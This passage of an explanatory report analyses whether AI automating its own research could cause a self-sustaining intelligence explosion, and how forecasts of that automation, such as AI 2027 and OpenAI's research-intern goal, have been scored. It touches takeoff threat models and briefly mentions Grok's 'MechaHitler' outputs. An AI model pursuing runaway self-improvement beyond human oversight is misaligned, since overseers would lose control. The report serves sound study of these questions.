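2. The doubling also gives the company twice as much research effort, if the same chips can now do the work of twice as many AI researchers.
3. To get the time for the next doubling, multiply the last one by the increase in work and divide by the increase in effort. With r at 1.2, this gives 12 × 1.78 / 2, or 10.7 months. With r at 0.7, it gives about 16 months.

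| Doubling of efficiency | Months if r = 1.2 | Months if r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Second | 10.7 | 16.2 |
| Third | 9.5 | 21.7 |
| Fourth | 8.5 | 29.3 |
| Fifth | 7.6 | 39.4 |

Five doublings take about four years if r is 1.2 and nearly ten if r is 0.7. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes 12 months. When r is 0.7, AI's help doesn't keep up with the growing difficulty, but progress is still faster than with a fixed human staff, who would need 32 months for the second doubling.

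If r stayed at 1.2, the doublings would shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into about nine years. No real process can double infinitely many times. One reason, which Toby Ord gives in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), is that each round of improvement takes time, because a company has to train a model, put it to work, and build its discoveries into the next model. Growth can become infinite only if the length of a round shrinks rapidly towards zero. If a round never took less than two months, progress could still be faster than exponential, for example with gains of 10%, 20% and 40% in successive rounds, but it would never become infinite.

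### Are ideas in AI getting harder to find?

Nicholas Bloom and colleagues showed in 2020 that steady progress in fields from agriculture to semiconductors has required ever more research effort. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a 2024 study of software by Ege Erdil and colleagues and Forethought's 2025 *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, also indicate that progress in software would not accelerate by itself if the number of researchers stayed the same. Noahpinion reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas fitted a model to AI research and concluded that its ideas, too, are probably getting harder to find.

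This evidence makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule it out. Ideas get harder to find in both columns of the table above. An explosion would depend on AI adding to the research effort faster than that difficulty grows.

When efficiency and effort both grow steadily, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Cunningham and colleagues collected estimates of efficiency growth that range from 2.5-fold a year, for pretraining the largest models, to 10-fold a year, for the whole training process. Staff numbers and computing power at leading AI companies have each grown about threefold a year. If effort grows at that rate, r would be between 0.8 and 2.1.

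The top of that range is probably too high. The tenfold estimate is recent, and effort may have been growing faster than threefold a year by then, which would make r lower. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months.

### Can more labour make up for limited computing power?

AI research takes computing power for experiments as well as labour. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10% for the final training of its models. AI could multiply a company's research labour within months, but not its supply of chips. So a self-sustaining speed-up depends partly on whether researchers can make up for the shortage of chips by choosing experiments more carefully.

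Economists express this as an elasticity of substitution, the measure Demirer's team used for code and the human work that follows it. In the table, labour increases 900-fold, as in Davidson and Houlden's threshold, while computing power stays constant. The table assumes that labour and computing power matter equally at the start and that r is 0.7. The last column converts the gain into years of progress at the recent rate of about threefold a year.

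| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort rises | Efficiency eventually rises | Years of ordinary progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 1.6 times | 0.4 |
| 1 | 30 times | 11 times | 2.2 |
| 2 | 240 times | 46 times | 3.5 |

These gains are one-off and don't include any further feedback. Even with r below 1, automation could bring several years' progress in a short time if labour substitutes well for chips, and almost none if it doesn't.

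Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity for AI research in 2025, using changes in the relative prices of labour and computing power, but their results were inconclusive. One difficulty is that nobody outside the companies knows whether experiments have to grow along with the models. If researchers can test an idea on a tiny model, they can keep running more tests. But if each test needs a tenth of the computing power of a full training run, the number they can run depends on their chips. Training runs have grown four- to fivefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold, so a company whose stock grew at the average rate could run fewer such tests every year, however many researchers it had.

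Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated that the efficiency of pretraining improved by 2.5 times a year for the largest models but only 1.5 times a year for small ones. Some new methods may therefore help only in huge training runs, and a company with a fixed number of chips would gain less from discovering them. Cunningham and colleagues suggest instead that researchers looked for methods that suit huge runs because their companies kept buying more chips. Researchers short of chips might find methods that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do.

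Most forecasters who have estimated the effect of increasing labour alone expect it to be modest. Todd estimates that making researchers 1.6 times as productive makes AI progress only about 1.2 times as fast, because progress also needs computing power. He reports Anthropic's estimate that making its researchers four times as productive would less than double its pace of progress. Both estimates are for people and AI working together today, and neither covers a 900-fold increase in labour.

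### How strong is the loop now?

Cunningham and colleagues examine whether AI progress could keep accelerating if the number of people and chips stopped growing, which they call a self-sustaining acceleration. In their model, more capable AI adds to research effort, which raises efficiency, which makes AI more capable. The strength of this loop is the product of three numbers, and the acceleration sustains itself if the product is greater than 1.

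1. Return to research. This is r, which they set at 1, because efficiency and effort have both been growing about threefold a year.
2. Effect of efficiency on capabilities. Comparing models trained with different amounts of computing power, they find that about 4.5 points on Epoch AI's index (ECI) go with each doubling. They assume that doubling efficiency has the same effect as doubling computing power. On the logarithmic scale that the model uses, this number is 6.5.
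3. Effect of capabilities on research effort. They found almost no direct evidence for this number, so they calculated how large it would have to be. Since 1 × 6.5 × 0.15 is about 1, one extra point on the index would have to raise research effort by 15%.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. The loop would therefore sustain itself if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

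Cunningham and colleagues then roughly estimated the loop's actual strength. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made programmers faster. In 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain. Spread evenly over the 16 points, that gain is about 9% per point, which implies a loop strength of about 0.6. The researchers conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration.

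The 9% figure is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold gain very likely an overestimate, and it describes Mythos Preview, not the model whose score they used. Labour is also only part of research effort. If productivity actually rose 1.6 times, as Greenblatt estimates, the figure falls to about 3% per point, and the loop would have a fifth of the strength it needs to sustain itself. Naam similarly concludes that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger.

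But an average over 16 points could hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come over the last eight points, the recent figure would be about 17% per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing. They point out that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. When Anthropic compared research decisions, Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025.

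The threshold is uncertain too. If r is 2.1, the threshold falls to about 7% per point, and the 9% estimate is already above it. If r is 0.8, the threshold rises to about 18%. In a METR note, two of the paper's authors describe the calibration as very loose and a first draft.

A loop that is too weak to sustain itself can still speed up progress a great deal. If its strength is 0.5, each gain leads to another half as large. The total is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, so AI progress would eventually settle at twice the speed it would have had without the loop. The doubling at Anthropic is therefore compatible with a loop too weak to sustain itself.

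*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes this feedback with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for an infection. Small improvements compound when the number is above 1 and fade when it is below 1. The number can pass 1 before any acceleration shows in the data, and progress can be rapid while the number is below 1, so the pace of progress alone doesn't show whether the number is above 1.

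### The case for an explosion and the case for bottlenecks

Davidson and his colleagues at Forethought, a research organisation, think that better software alone might be enough for an explosion. They hypothesise that AI able to handle the whole development cycle, from choosing research questions to testing the finished system, would quickly develop a better successor, which would develop a better one still. Improving software doesn't require building new chip factories, so this could happen faster than growth that depends on hardware.

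Dwarkesh Patel has moved towards this view. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he writes that AI may be only months away from matching the best human AI researchers. Until recently he thought superintelligence was most of a decade away, but he changed his mind after watching AI's progress on tasks where a verifier can check the results.

Naam, Narayanan and Kapoor expect fast AI progress but not a runaway acceleration. Naam argues that, because of diminishing returns, each gain in capability will produce a smaller speed-up than the one before. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that gains on tasks where a verifier can check the results would be enough to cause a runaway acceleration.

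A test by METR supports the sceptics. METR gave each of six models up to $10,000 to speed up the NanoGPT training run, starting from code that people had already improved dozens of times. The Decoder reports that human contributors had needed about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, for each 1% of speed-up, and that the models made only small contributions. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the models found some gains cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars.

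Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such agents to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot soon takes the low ones, and leaving it in the orchard longer adds little, but a taller robot can reach more. So the test is evidence that spending more on the same model soon stops helping, but it doesn't show how much the next model would add.

AI may also speed up only part of the work of making a model more efficient, and then Amdahl's law applies again. Suppose half the cost of training goes on a process that AI can improve and half on one that it can't. Cutting the cost of the first process by 90% lowers the total by 45%, and further improvements to it can save at most another 5% of the original total. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, which looks like the start of an explosion until the other process accounts for most of the remaining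 cost.

Data could be another limit. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that AI can produce its own training data for mathematics and code, where answers are easy to check. In other fields it may have to collect data from people or the physical world, unless a new method lets models learn from far fewer examples. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think progress is more likely to accelerate in abilities such as programming and mathematics than across the whole economy. The feedback loop could continue for those abilities even if AI improved slowly at everything else.

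However, Cunningham and colleagues' estimate leaves out the revenue that better models bring in. That revenue buys more chips and data, so a shortage of computing power need not last. This loop is slower because companies have to build data centres, and local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. METR found no convincing evidence that Anthropic would face major bottlenecks over the next year, but it had little confidence in this finding.

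### Which measurements would change the estimate most?

The effect of better models on research effort matters most, because the estimates above run from 3% to 17% per index point. Cunningham and colleagues propose measuring the gain from extra capability in a trial where an AI company could assign tasks at random to its newest model or the one before. Researchers would probably accept this more readily than METR's trials, since nobody would have to work without AI. If task times typically vary by a factor of two in either direction, about 800 tasks would be enough to detect a 15% difference.

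Such a trial would measure only labour. To find out how far labour can replace chips, a company could randomly give some teams extra researchers and others extra computing power. This would be expensive, though the company could cut the cost by using AI agents as the extra researchers. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a cheap survey that asks managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling either one alone would add little but doubling both would add a lot, chips are a bottleneck. Managers may misjudge this, as the programmers in METR's trial misjudged their own speed.

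To narrow the range for r, outsiders need to know how fast efficiency has grown inside the companies since 2024 and how the companies divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI agents. No public figures exist for the share spent on running agents.

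## How have forecasts of AI research automation been tested?

Estimates of how strongly better models speed up AI research differ more than fivefold, and forecasts of when AI will take over that research differ by decades. The accuracy of earlier forecasts is some guide to whom to believe, but few came with a clear rule for deciding whether they were right, and forecasters and companies have often judged their own forecasts.

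### How to score a forecast

To score a forecast, we need an event, a date, a probability, and a resolution criterion, which is the rule, fixed in advance, that decides whether the event happened. The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the average, over all the questions, of

(p − o)<sup>2</sup>

where p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

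Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people forecast, around the end of 2024, what would happen in AI by the end of 2025. Three of the questions were about whether OpenAI would raise its rating of the danger its models pose in a particular area, and OpenAI raised all three ratings.

| Area | Median probability | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 60% | 0.16 |
| Chemical, biological and nuclear weapons | 30% | 0.49 |
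| Model autonomy | 65% | 0.12 |

The average is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. If OpenAI had not changed the weapons rating, that question would have scored 0.09 and the average would have been 0.12, so with only three questions the result can depend on one event.

Because the difference is squared, forecasters get the lowest, and so best, expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who thinks an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 if she says 70%, and 0.30 if she exaggerates and says 100%.

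The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating for persuasion risk, and the median forecaster gave a 40% chance. OpenAI then dropped persuasion from its list of risk areas, so the question has no answer.

The forecast "AI will automate research" is too vague to test. Suppose that in December 2027 AI writes all of a company's code and runs every experiment, while people still choose what to investigate. Forecasters would disagree about whether AI had automated research, because the forecast doesn't say what counts as automation. It also gives no date, so a forecaster can always ask for more time instead of being proven wrong.

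### Which event is being forecast?

Forecasters have tried to fix this by defining milestones:

- An **automated coder** exists when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This definition appears in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The AI Futures Project is the group that wrote *AI 2027*.
- A **superhuman AI researcher** exists when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. This is the rough version that Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, gave in November.
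- OpenAI's **research intern** is a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction.
- OpenAI's **automated researcher** is a system that can "further progress on deep learning and alignment", in the words that The Indian Express quotes.
- A **doubled pace of progress** is the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, which requires AI to be the plausible cause. METR (2025) built a forecasting study around a tripled pace instead.

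These events could happen years apart. An AI that replaces every programmer might still need people to choose the experiments, and a company could double its pace of research long before it considered firing anyone.

The first two definitions are also hard to check because they concern a choice that no company is likely to face. Managers might say they would rather lose their engineers than their AI agents, but they will probably keep both. The doubled pace is measurable in principle, but only by someone with the company's data. OpenAI's description of an automated researcher doesn't set a threshold for success, and a system that proposed one useful training trick would arguably fit the description.

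### AI 2027 and its authors' grades

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a detailed story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, that fully automates its programming early in 2027 and has superintelligent AI by the end of that year. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who co-wrote the story, says that its timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing, and that they wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed.

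Detail makes a story easier to check but less likely to come true in full. If a story makes ten independent claims that are each 80% likely, the chance that all ten hold is about 11%. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) therefore grades the AI 2027 story on its pace instead. A score of 1 means that a quantity moved as fast as in the story, and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, OpenAI's valuation was $300 billion when the story came out. In the story, the leading company reaches $500 billion two months later, in June 2025. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, which is about a third of the predicted pace.

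The authors' overall grade was about 65% of the predicted pace. By July 2026 they put it at "more like 75%". Individual predictions varied widely:

- On the software-bug benchmark SWE-bench Verified, they predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion at the end of 2025, a little ahead of the predicted $18 billion.
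- METR's time horizon at 80% success grew at 1.04 times the pace of the authors' central forecast. But the graph they had originally published contained an error, and measured against that graph the pace was 0.66.
- The uplift from AI in software research scored only 17%. In a reply on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders explains that this was mostly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025.

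Revising a baseline can change whether a forecast looks accurate. Suppose forecasters estimate that AI makes research 1.3 times as fast today and predict 1.5 times for next year, but later lower their estimate for today to 1.1. If the figure is 1.3 a year later, it has risen by the predicted 0.2 from the revised baseline, but not at all from the original one.

The overall grade depends on how the individual grades are combined. The authors averaged them by category, which gave results between 58% and 66%, because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which they thought would otherwise get too much weight. A simple average of the 15 would have given 75%, and the median 84%.

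The dates depend heavily on which pace is used. The story's 2027 events begin 21 months after its publication. At 65% of the story's pace they would begin after 32 months, in December 2027, and at 84% after 25 months, in May 2027. The authors also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so in early 2026 they revised their forecast to put the period from automated programming to superintelligence between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

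Some of the descriptive predictions were too vague to grade well. The forecasters judged most of them on pace, including one that companies would "frequently" update their models instead of finishing them. A reader objected that they had never defined "frequently", which he had taken to mean every day or week. The story also had no incidents in 2025 as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, unless users provoked them. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler". The forecasters couldn't decide how far this counted against the prediction, since users had prompted part of the behaviour. They did get one clear quantity wrong. They had given the leading company a lead of three to nine months, and they now estimate zero to two.

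### Is AI progress now ahead of the scenario?

In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues announced that progress at Anthropic was ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*. They calculate that, if METR is right that the company's pace has doubled and about how much of that is due to AI, AI is making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. The scenario reaches that point five months later. Luisa Rodriguez, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, also places the matching point in the scenario in early 2027.

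At first sight the numbers suggest the opposite, because *AI 2027* gives a speed-up of 1.9 for the end of 2026. But that figure is for research on software alone. METR's covers all progress in capabilities, part of which comes from buying more computing power, and AI doesn't yet speed that up much. To compare them:

1. Suppose again that software research and growth in computing power each used to supply half of progress.
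2. Then software research would have to run 2.4 times as fast for overall progress to run 1.7 times as fast, since 0.5 × 2.4 + 0.5 = 1.7.
3. The story has 1.9 by the end of December, so Anthropic was already past that in October.

The claim therefore holds for METR's central estimate but fails if the true acceleration is much smaller. A software speed-up of 1.9 corresponds to overall progress 1.45 times as fast. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, the total must be at least 1.56 for the claim to hold, and METR would not be surprised by 1.3. Toby Ord attributes the jump at Mythos to a much larger training run and puts the remaining acceleration at about 1.4. That would make the software speed-up about 1.6 and put Anthropic slightly behind the story.

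Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that METR reached its conclusion mainly for other reasons, and that the index is only the part of its case that Anthropic let it publish. The economist Karthik Tadepalli used public data to try to cast doubt on the result, and says he ended up convinced. His check makes a large error in the index less likely, but it can't test METR's estimate of how much of the acceleration comes from AI.

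The comparison also covers only one quantity at one company. On another quantity, the 80% time horizon, *AI 2027* is far ahead of reality. The AI Futures Project says a trajectory as fast as *AI 2027* would bring that horizon to about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. Naam's figure for real research tasks inside OpenAI is 16 minutes, about 450 times shorter. The greater speed of expert staff would explain at most a factor of ten of that difference.

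### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that the company aimed to have an automated research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He added that it might fail completely. Because these were goals, he gave dates without probabilities.

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI declared that it had met the first goal, based on its own measurements. It said people still set its research priorities, which is consistent with its definition of an intern. However, its models had needed human help on most of the four- to eight-hour tasks they completed, and the definition refers to tasks that take a few days.

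Whether OpenAI met its goal depends on the definition of "intern", which it had not published in advance. If an intern is a system that researchers can usefully direct on tasks lasting several days, OpenAI's claim is plausible, since human interns also need help. If an intern must finish most such tasks alone, the company's data suggest that it hasn't met the goal. A rival company or an outside evaluator might have chosen the stricter definition. OpenAI's announcement is good evidence that its models do a lot of research work, but weak evidence that the company can forecast its own progress, since it set the goal, interpreted it and judged the result.

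### Greenblatt's underestimate

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has published some of the most specific forecasts about AI research, and his forecast for 2026 was too low. According to Mowshowitz, he expected AI to speed up AI progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 during the year. In April, he had written in *My picture of the present in AI* that AI made engineering at AI companies about 1.6 times as fast, but overall progress only about 1.15 times as fast.

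If METR's central estimate of about 1.7 is right, Greenblatt expected less than half of the speed-up. According to 80,000 Hours, he has said he was seriously wrong and called METR's findings a big update towards superintelligence within one to two years. On Ord's lower reading, though, AI's contribution would be about 1.3, at the top of Greenblatt's range. Greenblatt gave no probability for the range, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for it.

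He had already corrected one mistake earlier in the year. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) explains that he had expected models to manage easy-to-check tasks about four times as long as METR's time horizon implies. The factor now looked more like 20, and might even be over 100. This was one reason he switched from expecting slightly slower progress in 2026 than in 2025 to expecting faster progress.

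Cotra made a similar mistake in January 2026, when she forecast how far METR's time horizon would rise by the end of the year. By March she thought the forecast was much too low. METR's tests included 19 programming tasks that would take people more than eight hours, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, could solve 14 of them at least some of the time.

### Benchmark scores and real-world effects

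The survey Epoch AI analysed also included five questions about benchmarks, all of which had public scores at the end of 2025.

| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering; a score of 1 matches human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
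| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 41% |

The forecasters did well on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, but their forecasts for Cybench and OSWorld were clearly too low. Some had expected companies to hide high Cybench scores because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny.

The forecasts were too high only on SWE-bench, possibly because the benchmark itself is flawed. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems and found that at least 59.4% of those had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, so a model that had never seen the answers would struggle to score much above 84%. The survey's forecast of 88% and the 85% in *AI 2027* may therefore have been unreachable for such a model.

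Half of the 421 forecasters expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Even so, they underestimated the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025, forecasting $16 billion when the true figure was $30.4 billion. They overestimated how many Americans would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, expecting 2% when about 0.6% did. Cotra, who came third, also overestimated benchmark scores and greatly underestimated revenue. Forecasters who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as the others.

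### Expert panels and crowds

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters, people who have done unusually well in earlier forecasting contests, how likely it was that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters gave 2.3% and the experts 8.6%. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores. The superforecasters' Brier score was therefore 0.95 and the experts' was 0.84, both close to the worst possible score of 1.

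The institute's later panels were still too low on a hard coding benchmark, where they forecast a best score of 14% and AI reached 33%. In reporting its 2026 survey on the future of AI research, the institute wrote that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert substantially underestimates progress. The same experts may also underestimate research automation. But models improve fastest on tasks with a verifier, so the experts could underestimate benchmark scores and still be right about research.

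AI Impacts, a research project, has run larger surveys of AI researchers who had published at leading conferences. In 2016, the median answer gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by about 2061. The date was about 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents. Nobody can score these forecasts yet, but the median date moved 13 years closer in a single year, so it can't have been very reliable.

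The answers also depend on the wording. In 2023 the researchers gave 2047 for machines that can do every task, but 2116 for when every occupation can be fully automated. Machines that can do every task can presumably do every job, so there is little reason for a 69-year gap. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) adds that the answers changed greatly depending on whether the survey asked for the probability of an event by a given year or the year by which the event would have a given probability.

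Some of the shorter-range forecasts can now be checked. In 2016 the researchers expected AI to be able to write a high-school essay that would get a good grade by about 2026, and ChatGPT could arguably do this by early 2023.

On Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, the date has instead moved later. The median for the first general AI system was around 2030 in early 2025 and October 2032 by July 2026, even though models reached scores on mathematics and hacking tests in that period earlier than most forecasters had expected. This is partly because the question resolves only when a single system passes four kinds of test, including a long conversation with suspicious judges and the assembly of a complicated model car by a robot. If a system passes three of them years early and the fourth late, the question still resolves late. Automating AI research doesn't require a robot,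 so the median is weak evidence of when that will happen.

### Patterns in the record

The table collects the forecasts that have an outcome, or at least someone who claims one.

| Forecast | Made | Outcome | Who judged it | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025: 2.3% (superforecasters), 8.6% (experts) | 2022 | Happened in July 2025 | Outsiders | Too slow |
| Five benchmark scores for the end of 2025 | About the end of 2024 | Two clearly above the forecast, two close, one below | Survey organisers, from published scores | Somewhat too slow |
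| AI company revenue of $16 billion | About the end of 2024 | $30.4 billion | Survey organisers | Too slow |
| 2% of Americans most worried about technology | About the end of 2024 | About 0.6% | Survey organisers, from a poll | Too fast |
| Pace of *AI 2027* | April 2025 | 65%, later "more like 75%" | Its authors | Too fast |
| OpenAI's research intern by September 2026 | October 2025 | Declared met | OpenAI | Unclear |
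| Expert panels' 14% on a hard coding benchmark | After 2022 | 33% | Forecasting Research Institute | Too slow |
| Greenblatt's speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 | For 2026 | About 1.7 | METR, from Anthropic's data | Too slow, if METR is right |

Forecasts of benchmark scores have mostly underestimated progress, and experts without a special interest in fast progress made the largest errors. *AI 2027* and the survey's enthusiasts came much closer, sometimes because they extended existing trends and sometimes because they overshot.

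Forecasts of AI's effects outside the tests were wrong in both directions. Revenue grew faster than nearly everyone expected, while public concern grew more slowly. Programmers in METR's 2025 trial believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. A year later, Greenblatt thought AI was helping researchers less than METR now estimates. Patel has suggested that models become more impressive at the rate AI optimists predict, but more useful at the rate sceptics predict. Epoch AI thinks the survey largely supports him, except on revenue.

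A likely reason for the difference is that benchmark scores have a long history of similar tests, and companies work hard to raise them. Uplift and public opinion have much shorter records, and forecasters disagree about uplift's starting value.

### Why the tests are weak

People who grade themselves can choose among reasonable methods after they know the results. To its credit, *AI 2027* published a grade that made its forecasts look too hasty, and showed the alternatives. Anthropic's case is more awkward, because in August it judged that it was still below its own threshold of a doubled pace, but METR's calculation from its private numbers gave 1.97, according to 80,000 Hours. The uncertainty in that measurement is at least half a point, too large to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so whoever judged the question had a great deal of freedom.

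Forecasters also change their definitions while a forecast is pending. Between early 2025 and late 2026, Kokotajlo's favoured date moved from 2027 to about 2029, then to mid-2028, and back to 2027, partly because of new evidence and partly because he changed the criterion. In April he lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one. If horizons double every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

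By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had come to doubt that any finite time horizon corresponds to an automated coder (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Their preferred method now subtracts 1 from coding uplift and extrapolates the doubling of the remainder. For example, if this excess doubles every six months and an automated coder needs an uplift of 9, the excess must reach 8. That takes 18 months from an uplift of 2 today, or 24 months from an uplift of 1.5. This may well be a better method, but they have changed methods twice in a year, so they have no long record with any of them.

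Many forecasts are also conditional. Lifland and colleagues all expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately and substantially slows AI development. If it arrives in mid-2028 after several companies have paused for some months, the forecasters can say that the condition failed, and their critics can say that the pauses were too short to matter. METR's 2025 study asked participants to forecast the effects of a tripled pace of progress, using broad signs of upheaval such as an unprecedented rise in the world's energy consumption or a greater risk of disasters on the scale of COVID-19. Nobody can score those answers unless the pace triples.

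Finally, how much AI speeds up its own development is the most important quantity, but companies keep it secret. Only Anthropic has let outsiders measure it, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that mattered. If a forecaster predicts that OpenAI's pace will double in 2027, no one outside OpenAI can currently check the prediction.

### The forecasts that will be most informative

A pending forecast is most useful when people disagree strongly about it. If one forecaster gives an event a 60% chance and another gives it 6%, and it happens, the odds that the first has the better understanding rise tenfold. If it doesn't happen, the odds that the second does rise only about 2.4 times, because the first had already given that outcome a 40% chance.

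Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Greenblatt found this too vague to test, so Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* turns it into a testable version, which he gives about a 6% chance of coming true. The outcome will be known within months. A failure would be weak evidence against Anthropic, which didn't state a probability, but a success would be strong evidence against nearly everyone else's forecasts.

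Several of the forecasts in *AI 2027* can be checked at the end of December 2026. Besides the speed-up of 1.9 and the time horizon of three working weeks, it forecast that the leading company would have annualised revenue of $55 billion and a valuation of $2.5 trillion. Revenue is already ahead of the scenario, according to Second Thoughts. The AI Futures Project warned early in the year that even with these results it would be hard to be very confident about whether a rapid takeoff will begin in 2027.

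The forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 matters more, but it is a weaker test of the people who follow AI most closely, because their forecasts differ less. Lifland and colleagues think it likely, while *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts it below 50%. If their probabilities were 60% and 40%, either outcome would favor one forecast over the other by a factor of only 1.5. The outcome would be much stronger evidence about forecasters who expect the change in the 2030s or later. Greenblatt's median for automated AI research was 2031 before METR's findings, according to Patel. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of April and May 2026, the median date among experts who expected artificial general intelligence this century was 2050. Several of these people have since moved to earlier dates because of the same METR assessment, so an error in it would make them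 all wrong together.

OpenAI's target of an automated researcher by March 2028 could become the best test. It has a fixed date, and outsiders can compare it with Clark's estimate of a 60% chance that AI will be able to build its own successor by the end of that year. But "automated researcher" is vaguer than "intern", and OpenAI alone judged the intern. The target would be a real test if, before it has a candidate system, OpenAI published the tasks, the pass mark and the amount of human help allowed, and if someone outside the company then graded the results.
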